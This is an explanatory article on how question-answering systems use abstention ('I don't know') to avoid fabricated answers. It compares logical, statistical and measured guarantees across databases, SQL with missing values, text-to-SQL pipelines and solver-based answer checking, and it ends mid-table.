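# Abstention as a guarantee against fabricated answers in question-answering systems

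## Abstention, fabrication and three kinds of guarantee

A question-answering system is a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language, such as a chatbot, a customer-service assistant or a search engine that replies in sentences. Many of these systems now rely on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They sometimes give a fluent, definite answer that is false or that nothing in their evidence supports. Researchers call this kind of fabricated answer a hallucination.

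One remedy is to let the program abstain, which means returning an explicit output such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, described this "reject option" as already 60 years old. Each question then has three possible outcomes: a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ranks a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. They call this three-way split deliberately simple. It treats a date that is wrong by one day the same as a lethal dosage. What abstention can guarantee depends on how a program decides whether to answer, which depends on where its answers come from.

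### Where answers come from

A symbolic system stores facts as records, often with rules for combining them. Suppose it stores that Maria is Elena's mother and that Elena is Ana's mother, along with the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother. To answer "Who is Ana's grandmother?", the program translates the question into a formal query, derives the answer from the facts and rules, and returns "Maria". If the facts and rules don't yield an answer, it abstains. A recent example is LatWeave, which stores its knowledge in a lattice, a kind of ordered mathematical structure. According to *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026), LatWeave has to abstain when a fact is missing from the lattice, and there is no cut-off to tune.

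A retrieval-based system searches a collection of documents for passages that look relevant and gives the best few to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The natural test of an answer is whether a passage supports it, meaning that the answer must be true if the passage is. The system can abstain when the search finds nothing or when no passage supports the model's draft answer.

A neural system on its own looks nothing up. The language model composes its reply word by word from probabilities that training has fixed, and its facts do not sit anywhere as separate entries that an engineer could inspect or strike out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked one such model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday on three occasions, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It produced three different dates, all wrong. To abstain, a system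 of this kind needs some sign that an answer is shaky, usually a confidence score, which is a number attached to each candidate answer. (Three dates for one birthday would itself be a fairly good sign.)

### False answers and unsupported answers

An answer can be called fabricated because it is false or because it is unsupported, meaning that it goes beyond the system's evidence but may still be true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how these two senses developed. Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for output unrelated to the source text, and researchers in summarization used it for anything the source did not support, whether or not it was true. The word later came to mean factual errors.

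Checking whether the retrieved text supports an answer can block a true answer and let a false one through. For example, a system asked "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" might retrieve an article about the chancellery building that names nobody, and its language model might supply the right name anyway. The check would block this true answer because the article doesn't support it. Another system might retrieve a profile from 2019 and reply "Angela Merkel". The check would let this answer through because the profile fully supports it, even though it has been false since December 2021.

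Being unsupported is also weaker than being contradicted. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write *R* ⊭ *c* when a reference text *R* gives insufficient evidence for a claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when it contradicts the claim. From these they build two tests:

- The faithfulness test flags an answer if any claim in it is unsupported.
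- The factual-correctness test flags an answer only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific factual claim that is untrue.

The tests give different verdicts on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. A human annotator applying the factual-correctness test marked 44.7 percent of 300 answers from Llama-3-8B as hallucinated. GPT-5.4, acting as an automatic judge of the same answers, flagged 81 percent when its prompt asked about faithfulness and 47 percent when it asked about factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7's rates differed much less, at 48 and 44 percent. A published "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which fault it counts, and with some judges it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

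Some claims don't fit neatly into either category. Liu and colleagues imagine a system that has retrieved a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The system replies that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. Liu and colleagues rate the capital false and the population "unknown". Under their definition, only false claims make an answer a hallucination, whereas a support check would reject both claims.

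The guarantee a system can offer depends on whether "fabricated" means unsupported or false. A program can check whether an answer is supported because it has the source passages. Its only information about the world comes from those sources, so it cannot check truth directly, and any guarantee that answers are true must assume that the sources are right.

### What counts as "I don't know"

The research literature often uses "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), says a system should abstain if any of three scores is too low: whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is, and how well the exchange fits human values. The third score covers refusals on grounds of harm. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may well be able to give the correct recipe. Its refusal then withholds a true answer that someone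 might misuse, which is a separate subject from preventing false answers.

Wen and colleagues also count hedged replies, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", as partial abstention. When counting errors, it is safer to treat a hedged reply that contains a definite answer as an answer, because a user can act on it and it can be wrong. Silence does not count as abstention either. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, treats abstention as an output the user can see, distinct from a program that runs forever without replying.

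"There is no answer" differs from "I don't know" because it is a claim about the world and can be false. If a user asks which US president was born in Hawaii, "None" is wrong, whereas "I don't know" is merely unhelpful. If the user asks for the capital of Freedonia, "It has none" is right. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also lists "Any answer is wrong for this question" separately from "I don't know". A program that reports "none" whenever it finds no matching record can give a false answer, since a failed search shows that nothing exists only if the records are complete.

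Confidence scores give little help with questions that have no answer. In the experiments of *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), these questions received scores in the same range as ordinary questions that the model answered wrongly. A cut-off could exclude them only by also excluding many questions that the model would have answered correctly. Saying "I don't know" to a question the system could have answered correctly is called a false abstention, and it is the main drawback of caution.

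### Coverage, selective risk and soundness

Two numbers describe how a system uses its right to abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong, leaving abstentions out of the count. Geifman and El-Yaniv write them as

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[*ℓ*(*x*) · *g*(*x*)] / coverage

with the loss term slightly shortened here. E is the average over all the questions the system might receive, *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers question *x* and 0 if it abstains, and *ℓ*(*x*) is 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

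Suppose three systems each receive the same 1,000 questions.

| System | Answers given | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 900 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 10% |
| Cautious | 400 | 4 | 396 | 40% | 1% |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined (0/0) |

A guarantee against fabrication means little unless it is reported with the system's coverage, the share of inputs it answers. A program that always prints "I don't know" meets any limit on wrong answers, however strict, but nobody would use it. Imamura states formally that abstaining on every input trivially avoids hallucination, so the real question is how many inputs a system can answer while still avoiding it.

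The choice between the other two systems depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The broad system then scores 810 − 90*L* and the cautious one 396 − 4*L*. The broad system scores higher when *L* is below about 4.8, and the cautious system scores higher above that. When *L* is above 99, both scores are negative, so always abstaining is best.

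The table does not show that the cautious system is better engineered, because the broad system might also make four errors or fewer if it gave only its 400 highest-confidence answers. For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their risk at matched coverage.

The error rate also depends on whether one divides by all questions or only by those answered. On a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered only 36.8 percent of the questions and gave wrong answers to 20.8 percent of them all. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was therefore about 57 percent. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) asks researchers to report accuracy on the answered questions, coverage and the rate of wrong answers together, which would reveal such cases.

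Soundness is the all-or-nothing counterpart of selective risk. A system is sound if every answer it gives is correct, relative to stated premises. Imamura defines the property for yes-or-no questions: the statement is true whenever the system outputs Yes and false whenever it outputs No. Abstaining never makes a system unsound. The definition depends only on inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a database and a neural network. The silent system above is sound because it never answers, but the cautious one is not, because only 396 of its 400 answers are right.

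### Logical guarantees, statistical guarantees and measured rates

A logical guarantee is a proof that each answer is correct if the stored facts, the rules and the reading of the question are correct. It holds for each question, including rare ones and ones chosen to cause trouble, because the proof does not depend on how often a question comes up. If any of the conditions is false, the answer can be wrong. For example, if the records name the wrong woman as Elena's mother, the program will derive the wrong grandmother for Ana even though its reasoning is valid. The program may also misread the question and give the correct answer to a different one.

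A statistical guarantee is a bound on average selective risk. The designer takes a calibration set, meaning questions with known answers held out from training, and uses it to choose a score λ above which the system answers. In the form that Geifman and El-Yaniv gave it, the guarantee reads

Pr(selective risk > α) < δ

where α is the highest selective risk allowed and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails because the calibration set happened to be unrepresentative. It applies to future questions drawn independently from the same source as the calibration questions. With an image classifier that could offer five guesses per picture, they guaranteed an error of at most 2 percent with probability 99.9 percent, at a coverage of almost 60 percent.

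That is a strong result for a neural network, but the guarantee covers only the average error rate. With α at 1 percent, a system that gives 10,000 answers can get about 100 of them wrong without breaching the bound, and all 100 could be about the same rare disease. The guarantee also doesn't cover users whose questions differ from the calibration questions.

A measured rate is the error rate observed on a particular test set, such as the cautious system's 1 percent. It is true of that test without any assumptions, but it guarantees nothing about other questions. A statistical guarantee needs two assumptions. If the system's cut-off was fixed before the test, and if the 400 answered questions are a random sample of those it will answer in future, the standard binomial calculation puts its true selective risk below about 2.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. In most published evaluations,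 nobody has checked these assumptions.

Different kinds of assurance are easy to confuse. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* reports a near-zero "leak rate", which is a measured rate and not a logical guarantee, although LatWeave's structural rule for abstaining suggests one. A confidence threshold can also be just a setting, with no statistical guarantee behind it. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* calls its own threshold "an empirical operating parameter".

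### A system that never fabricates

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues described a very simple machine in response to the many writers who have argued that hallucination is inevitable. The machine has a database that holds a fixed list of questions with their answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator that handles any properly written sum, such as "3 + 8". It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

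The construction shows that not every question-answering system has to fabricate answers. It also improves on the silent system, since the calculator alone can answer an enormous number of different sums. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are language models that have had only their first round of training on text. They attribute hallucination in these models to the statistics of that training.

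The argument depends on not scoring "I don't know" as an error. Some proofs of inevitability assume that each input has a single correct output and that any other output is a mistake. Under that rule, the database and calculator are wrong on nearly every input. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* rejects the rule on the ground that "I don't know" differs from the correct output without being a wrong answer. That seems right, at least when the concern is people acting on falsehoods.

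The construction leaves open nearly everything a user would care about. Its guarantee is logical, so it holds only if the stored facts are true. If whoever compiled the database typed "Ag" for gold, the machine will return "Ag" every time. It also avoids having to interpret questions by accepting only fixed wordings and well-formed sums. Someone who types "what do chemists write for gold" gets "I don't know" unless the designer adds a component that interprets free wording, and that component can make mistakes. The machine would presumably answer only a tiny fraction of the questions people put to an assistant. The obvious way to answer more is to store more facts and add rules for combining them, but the guarantee then depends on every added fact and rule being correct.

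## Answers derived from databases and logical rules

The database-and-calculator machine that Kalai and colleagues described can return a fact only if somebody typed it in. Rules let a program answer questions whose answers nobody stored. Take a hospital program whose knowledge base holds two facts and one rule:

- allergic(Ivan, penicillins)
- belongs(amoxicillin, penicillins)
- if allergic(*p*, *c*) and belongs(*d*, *c*), then unsafe(*d*, *p*)

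In words, if patient *p* is allergic to drug class *c*, and drug *d* belongs to that class, then *d* is unsafe for *p*. A nurse asks, "Is amoxicillin unsafe for Ivan?" The program goes through four steps:

1. It translates the question, correctly in this case, into the formal query unsafe(amoxicillin, Ivan).
2. No stored fact matches the query, so it looks for a rule with a matching conclusion, and sets *d* to amoxicillin and *p* to Ivan.
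3. It searches for a class *c* that satisfies both conditions of the rule, and finds penicillins.
4. Both conditions now match stored facts. The derivation is finished, and the program answers "Yes".

If the nurse asks about ibuprofen instead, the search runs out of facts and rules to try, and the program answers "I don't know".

Write *K* for the knowledge base and *q* for the query. Logicians write *K* ⊢ *q* when a derivation leads from *K* to *q*, and *K* ⊨ *q* when *q* is true in every situation in which everything in *K* is true. The soundness theorem connects the two:

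if *K* ⊢ *q*, then *K* ⊨ *q*

If all the facts and rules in a program's knowledge base are true, then everything the program can derive from them is also true. Each step of a derivation is either a stored fact or the result of applying a rule to earlier steps, so no step can introduce a falsehood.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the facts are correct, which the mother in the grandmother example was not, because she was wrongly recorded. The theorem does help trace such a mistake, since a false answer must have at least one false fact or rule in its derivation. For Ivan's amoxicillin, there are only three to check.

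### When a missing record means "no"

The hospital program can answer "Yes" or "I don't know", but never "No", because facts and rules of this form do not yield negations. Staff could store negative facts one at a time, such as a negative skin test result. To do the same, an airline timetable would need an entry for every flight that does not exist.

As a shortcut, designers usually make the closed-world assumption, formalized by Raymond Reiter in 1978, that any statement the program cannot derive is false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement the program cannot derive could still be true. Programs apply the closed-world assumption through negation as failure, concluding "not *q*" when a search for *q* fails. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, has worked this way since its early days.

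Whether the shortcut is safe depends on the records, as two databases show.

| | Airline timetable | Patient record |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Every flight the airline runs | Allergies that someone happened to note |
| Question | Is there a Sunday flight to Cork? | Is the patient allergic to penicillin? |
| Search for a matching entry | Fails | Fails |
| Closed-world reply | "No", which is correct | "No", which is a fabricated negative |
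| Open-world reply | "I don't know", a false abstention | "I don't know", which is right |

If the patient has no allergy, the closed-world "No" is true but unsupported. If the patient does have one, the answer is false, and a doctor may act on it. The program performs the same search in both columns, and nothing in its logic distinguishes a justified "No" from an unjustified one. The difference depends on whether the people who keep the records have made them complete.

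Keith Clark showed in 1978 that negation as failure is correct as long as we read every "if" in the rules as "if and only if". For the patient record, that would mean Ivan is allergic to a drug class only if the record lists it, which nobody has established.

Negation as failure makes the program more fragile in two other ways. First, if a search stops early, say at a time limit, the program can treat it as a failed search and return a false "No", whereas without negation as failure it would only leave the question unanswered. Second, the program can mishandle either-or facts. If Ivan's notes record a reaction to "codeine or morphine" without specifying which, the program can derive neither allergy, so the closed-world assumption denies both, which contradicts the notes.

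Rules that use negation as failure can be circular. Suppose a duty roster has the rules "Lea is on call if Ben is not" and "Ben is on call if Lea is not". The program can't decide whether Lea is on call without first deciding whether Ben is, and vice versa. In 1988, Allen Van Gelder and colleagues proposed the well-founded semantics, which gives both "Lea is on call" and "Ben is on call" a third truth value, "unknown", so that a program can abstain. But a statement becomes "unknown" only through this kind of circularity. One that no fact or rule could support is still treated as false, so the program doesn't abstain on it.

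### Stating where the records are complete

The fix is to declare which parts of a database are complete. A completeness statement might be "this table lists every flight from Leeds this winter", or "on 3 March a pharmacist went through Ivan's drug allergies with him and recorded them all". If a search fails, the program answers "No" only when completeness statements cover everything the query depends on, and otherwise abstains. Researchers call this a partial closed world.

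A query's answer is complete if every table it uses is complete. Suppose the airline has declared its tables of flights and airports complete, but not its log of delays. If someone asks whether any Sunday flight goes to an airport with a rail link, the program can safely answer "No" when it finds none, because the query uses only the two complete tables. If someone asks whether a Sunday flight ever arrived an hour late, the program has to abstain when it finds no entry, because the log may have gaps.

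Marking which records are complete lets a hospital database answer "No" without assuming that every record is complete. Staff have to maintain these marks, and the answer can be wrong if a mark is out of date, since an allergy list that was complete in March may not be complete in June.

### Certain answers

Often a record exists but one of its values is missing. Databases mark the gap with a placeholder called NULL. Libkin (2016), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, uses the standard definition of a correct answer in this situation, which dates from around 1980. An answer is certain if it holds however one fills the gaps:

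cert(*Q*, *D*) = ⋂ { *Q*(*D′*) : *D′* is a complete database compatible with *D* }

Here *D* is the database with gaps, *Q*(*D′*) is the set of answers to the query *Q* on a filled-in version *D′*, and ⋂ keeps only the answers common to all these sets. Like soundness, the guarantee is conditional. A certain answer is true as long as the real state of affairs is one of the compatible databases *D′*.

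The choice of world again determines which databases count as compatible. On the closed-world reading, *D′* is *D* with each NULL replaced by a value. On the open-world reading, *D′* may also contain any number of extra rows, so a missing row in the allergy table alone can never make "Ivan has no penicillin allergy" certain.

Certain answers are hard to compute. For queries in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every", the problem is coNP-complete on the closed-world reading, as Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Coping with Incomplete Data*. No known algorithm for coNP-complete problems is fast in every case. On the open-world reading, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve it in general.

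*Incomplete Information* (2018), a set of lecture slides, derives the closed-world result from a colouring puzzle. Any network of points and lines can be stored as a table in which each row contains the two endpoints of a line. Each point is entered as its own unknown value, which stands for its colour and is repeated wherever the point appears. The question is whether the table contains at least four different colours or a line with the same colour at both ends. Filling in the unknown values colours the network, so "yes" is certain exactly when three colours are too few to keep neighbouring points different. A program that always found certain answers quickly would also quickly solve this puzzle, which is famously hard.

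Queries without negation don't have this problem. A program can treat each NULL as a distinct new value, run the query normally, and discard any resulting row that contains a NULL. The remaining rows are exactly the certain answers, on either reading.

### How SQL handles a missing value

Most business databases use the query language SQL, whose designers put speed first. Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, illustrate the consequences with a tiny bookshop. It has three orders (Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3), two customers (Cust1 and Cust2) and two payments. Originally the second payment was for Ord2, but that value has gone missing:

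| Customer | Order paid for |
|---|---|
| Cust1 | Ord1 |
| Cust2 | NULL |

The single gap changes the result of three simple queries:

| Question | SQL result before the gap | SQL result with the gap | Certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers have no paid order? | none | Cust2 | none |
| Which orders are unpaid? | Ord3 | none | none |
| Which customers paid for Ord2 or for an order other than Ord2? | Cust1, Cust2 | Cust1 | Cust1, Cust2 |

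In the top row, SQL returns an answer that is not certain, because the missing value could be Ord2. In the bottom row, it misses a certain answer, since any order is either Ord2 or something else. Libkin calls the first error "an outright lie" and the second "hiding some of the truth", and considers the first worse. SQL must make at least one of these errors in some cases, because evaluating SQL is always fast and computing certain answers is not.

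The invented answer comes from the way SQL treats negation. Comparing NULL with an order number gives "unknown". The inner query looks for an order that Cust2 has paid for and keeps only the rows where the comparison is true. It drops "unknown" along with "false", so its result is empty, and the outer "not exists" turns that empty result into a definite yes. As in the allergy example, the failure to confirm a payment is treated as proof that there was none. In queries without negation, SQL never returns an uncertain row.

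Console and colleagues describe a theorem about first-order queries in which missing values are filled at random from an unlimited supply. Under that assumption, even uncertain answers are true with probability 1 if they are obtained by treating each NULL as a new value. Real missing values rarely fit the assumption. For example, if every payment in the bookshop is for one of its three orders, then Cust2 has certainly paid for something, and the invented answer is false.

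To find out how often this happens, Guagliardo and Libkin used TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale business, and added typical textbook queries containing negation. They randomly deleted between 0.5 and 10 percent of the values in columns where gaps are possible. For each rate, they generated 100 databases and ran every query five times on each. All the queries returned uncertain answers, even with only 0.5 percent of values missing, and in extreme cases nearly every answer was uncertain. These figures are lower bounds, because the detection programs caught only some of the bad rows. However, they deliberately chose queries with negation, so the results don't give an error rate for SQL queries in general.

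A query can be rewritten before it runs so that it returns only answers that are certain to be correct. To list the customers without a paid order, the rewritten query starts with the customers known for certain and removes anyone who *could* match a paid order. The missing value next to Cust2 could be Ord2, so the query removes Cust2. An earlier rewriting scheme with the same guarantee ran out of memory on databases of fewer than 1,000 rows. In tests, the new scheme slowed half of the queries by less than 4 percent. Some queries became over a thousand times faster, because the original queries spent most of their time looking for wrong answers. Others ran at half speed on a one-gigabyte database and at a quarter of the speed on ten gigabytes.

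Guagliardo and Libkin proved that the rewritten queries return only certain answers. They could not prove that the queries find all of them, and in contrived cases the queries find none. In their tests on a handful of queries, the method missed no certain answers that ordinary SQL had found.

Database users are divided over such a trade. In *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 people, recruited largely through mailing lists and online forums. More than 80 percent encounter NULLs often or regularly. Most accept SQL's behaviour on simple queries, but many are unhappy with its answers when queries involve negation or totals. Some would prefer fewer rows with firmer guarantees, some want more rows, and others would settle for a warning.

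Database users don't agree on what a NULL means. Nearly all think it can mean that no value applies, and a majority think it can also stand for an unknown value. A blank date of death usually means the patient is alive. A program that treats the blank as an unknown date will consider only possible versions of the database in which the patient is dead, and its "certain" answers will be wrong.

### False facts

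Certain answers protect against missing data, but not against wrong entries, whether they come from typing errors or attackers. The risk is greatest in knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts in the form subject, relation, object. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) describes Wikidata as the largest open knowledge graph, with over 120 million entities. Wikidata imports data from Wikipedia and specialist databases, and anyone can edit it.

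Its factual error rate is hard to establish, and the figures in circulation measure something else. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites work by Santos and colleagues on statements that give several values for the same property, such as several awards for one person. They put the prevalence of such statements that also lack a mandatory qualifier at 0.24 percent, or over a million statements. This figure measures violations of formatting rules rather than factual errors, since a statement can be true without a mandatory qualifier or false with all of them.

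Measuring how many of a graph's facts are true requires checking them by hand, and nobody can do that for a whole graph. *KGEval* (2016) tested a method for estimating the accuracy of two automatically built graphs, NELL and YAGO2, but used only samples of them because of the expense. Usually, experts mark each fact in a sample as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, a procedure set out in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026). With a suitable sampling scheme, the average of these marks estimates the accuracy of the whole graph, and a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be. For example, if experts found 20 errors in a random sample of 1,000 facts, the true error rate would probably lie between about 1.2 and 3.1 percent.

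The experts' verdicts are a little uncertain. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026), two annotators used a three-point scale to judge facts from DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia. For randomly chosen entities, their observed agreement was 0.97 and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70, though the number of facts was very small.

A low error rate per fact does not carry over to derived answers. Suppose 2 percent of facts are false, independently of one another, and an answer depends on five of them. The chance that all five are true is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, so roughly one such derivation in ten uses a false fact. (A few of those answers will be right by luck.)

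Errors in classification are even worse, because a rule can spread them to every member of a class. Zhao and Takeda confirmed that several areas of Wikidata contain wrong classifications and subclass links that are too general. If someone filed all antibiotics under penicillins, the hospital program would derive that every antibiotic is unsafe for Ivan, and the soundness theorem would still hold because the derivation is correct.

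### Contradictory facts

Suppose two hospitals merge their records. One has Ivan's blood group as A and the other as B, and a rule allows each patient only one group. From the entry for A and the rule, it follows that Ivan's group is not B. Classical logic can now derive anything at all:

1. Ivan's group is B. (Stored fact.)
2. So either Ivan's group is B or amoxicillin is safe for Ivan. (An "either-or" is true if one side is.)
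3. Ivan's group is not B. (Derived above.)
4. So amoxicillin is safe for Ivan.

Every step is valid, and the same four lines would prove any other statement. The system is still sound, but only trivially. Soundness requires a derived statement to be true in every situation where the whole knowledge base is true, and here there are no such situations. Ordinary databases avoid this problem because they don't search for derivations like this one. A plain SQL query would return both blood groups, at least one of which is wrong.

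Consistent query answering is a way to go on using such records without first deciding which entry is right. A repair is a version of the database that obeys the rules and differs from the original as little as possible, in the sense that no smaller set of deletions and additions would do. Ivan's record has two repairs, one without the A entry and one without the B entry. *Incomplete Information* defines the consistent answers as those common to all repairs:

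cert_IC(*Q*, *D*) = ⋂ { *Q*(*Dᵣ*) : *Dᵣ* is a repair of *D* }

where IC stands for the integrity constraints, the rules that the data must obey. Asked for Ivan's blood group, the program abstains, because the repairs disagree. Questions about his allergies are unaffected, since the conflict doesn't touch those entries and both repairs contain them.

The number of repairs doubles with every independent conflict of this kind, so 30 patients with two recorded blood groups each give over a billion repairs. A program can answer some queries without listing the repairs. To return patients' blood groups, for example, it only has to leave out patients whose entries disagree, which takes a short addition to the SQL query.

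Some other queries require a check that SQL cannot express. Suppose three patients each have two conflicting bed entries, for bed 1 and bed 2. Whichever entries are right, two of the patients must share a bed, so "yes" is a consistent answer to "Do any two patients share a bed?" In general, the program must check whether the entries allow every patient to have a different bed. For some fairly simple queries, deciding whether an answer is consistent is coNP-complete, like deciding whether an answer is certain.

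Consistent answers are also guaranteed to be true only if one of the repairs is accurate. If both hospitals were wrong and Ivan's blood group is O, both repairs still support the answer that it is not O. The method also detects only conflicts. If only one hospital had recorded a blood group, and recorded it wrongly, there would be nothing to repair, and the program would return the false entry as a consistent answer.

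## Translating questions into formal queries

The guarantees for databases and rules begin only once a formal query exists, and most people ask questions in ordinary language. A language model can write the query for them, which gives a pipeline of three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal query. This may be SQL, a formula of logic, or a statement for a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.
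2. A database, solver or proof checker works out the result.
3. A template or a language model puts the result back into words.

The soundness theorem covers only the second step. If *t*(*x*) is the query that the model writes for question *x*, a derivation proves that *K* ⊨ *t*(*x*). No proof about the query can establish whether *t*(*x*) means the same as *x*.

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for systems that turn questions into SQL, records a mistake of this kind. Its orchestra database has a table of shows with a column for attendance but none for capacity.

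- Question: What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?
- Translation: SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show
- Result: 1326.4

A program that puts this result into words will reply that the average capacity is about 1,326. That number is the average attendance, and the average capacity is higher unless every show sold out. The reply is wrong even though the attendance figures may all be true and the database averaged them correctly. The right reply is "I don't know". A user would struggle to spot the error, because the query looks much like the question and the number is plausible for a concert hall.

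### Rejecting malformed translations

The easiest safeguard is to abstain when a query doesn't parse or refers to something that doesn't exist. The database would have returned an error if the model had written avg(capacity), but the query it wrote passes this check.

A translation can pass a check on its form even if it captures none of the original's meaning. The pipeline in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) translated theorems into Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. It counted a translation as a success if the file compiled, meaning that Lean found no errors in it. All five files in the first run were empty, and Lean finds no errors in an empty file.

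Many designers send the error message back to the model and let it try again, which raises coverage but also lets more mistranslations through. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements into Lean, and used two language models to judge whether each translation that compiled kept the original meaning. Without error messages, 54 translations compiled and the judges rejected 9 (17 percent). With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76 (37 percent).

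### Declining questions the database cannot answer

Half the test questions in TrustSQL have no correct SQL query. Some ask about missing columns, and others need outside knowledge or a kind of analysis that SQL can't do. A system earns 1 point for a right answer, or for abstaining on an unanswerable question. It earns 0 for abstaining on an answerable one and loses *c* points for any wrong answer, including every answer to an unanswerable question. Its score φ*c* is the average over all questions, so comparing the scores for *c* = 0 and *c* = 10 reveals how often it is wrong:

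wrong answers as a share of all questions = (φ₀ − φ₁₀) / 10

The following counts come from applying this calculation to the published scores for 952 questions about flights, half of them answerable. In each system, GPT-3.5 writes the SQL, and GPT-4o does any filtering or error checking.

| Design | Right answers | Wrong answers to answerable questions | Answers to unanswerable questions | Share of answerable questions answered | Selective risk |
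|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out unanswerable questions, then write SQL | 376 | 81 | 6 | 96% | 19% |
| Write SQL five times, answer only if all five agree | 164 | 14 | 10 | 37% | 13% |
| Filter, write SQL, then check it for errors | 43 | 3 | 0 | 10% | 7% |

The filter catches all but 6 of the 476 unanswerable questions in this set, but it does little about bad translations of answerable ones. Adding the error check removes nearly all of these bad translations, but also almost nine in ten of the right answers. The voting system has no filter, and five samples from one model can all contain the same mistake.

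A system that always abstains scores 50 at any penalty, since half the questions are unanswerable. With a penalty of 10, Lee and colleagues' 14 systems beat that score only twice across four sets of questions, and one of the two that did answered only one question.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but more recent abstention rates are scarce. *M3* (2025) tested a hospital-database assistant, built on the small open model gpt-oss-20B, with 100 unanswerable questions. The assistant abstained on 69, ran a query on columns that did not match the question in 12, as in the orchestra example, and answered from general knowledge in 15. *Query Carefully* (2025) gives the model explicit rules for declining and examples of unanswerable questions. The examples did not worsen its answers to ordinary questions. The interface also displays the SQL so that users can inspect it.

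### Pairing a language model with a solver

Questions about rules and conditions often need more than a database lookup. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, and so whether a conclusion follows from them. In 2023, three research systems paired language models with solvers. Logic-LM translates a problem into one of several formal languages and revises translations that fail. SatLM has the model state the constraints and leaves all the reasoning to the solver. LINC translates a problem into first-order logic several times and takes a majority vote over the solver's results. *FoVer*, by Pei, Du and Jin, applies the method to text that a model has already written, translating its reasoning into logic so that a solver can check it.

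Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, for companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. A language model first turns the policy document into a set of rules *M*, which staff can correct. For each chatbot answer, three models then separately translate the exchange into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. The service approves the answer as "Valid" only when

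*M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C*

Otherwise it reports the problem, such as a conclusion that contradicts the rules, a missing condition, or translations that disagree.

In an example about park tickets, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season, and the chatbot answers no. With the full 40 percent senior discount, the ticket costs $35.75 after fees and tax. But the policy also lets visitors buy $15 of credit for $9. Using credit cuts the discount to 25 percent but lowers the total to about $35.34, which the senior can afford. The solver found that "no" doesn't follow from the rules, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted it.

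AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud division, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99 percent. The nearest figure in the technical paper is 99.4 percent, which An and colleagues call "soundness" and define as

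1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The service made 1,689 decisions and wrongly approved 10 answers, which gives it a score of 99.4 percent. But it approved only 179 answers, so 5.6 percent of its approvals were wrong. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent. Like the silent system, a service that approved nothing would have a perfect score, so An and colleagues also report recall, the share of correct answers approved, which was 14.9 percent. They measured wrong approvals against all decisions because their customers wanted to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, but for a person who has just received an approved answer, the relevant figure is the 5.6 percent.

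The same test covered several alternatives:

| Method | Answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
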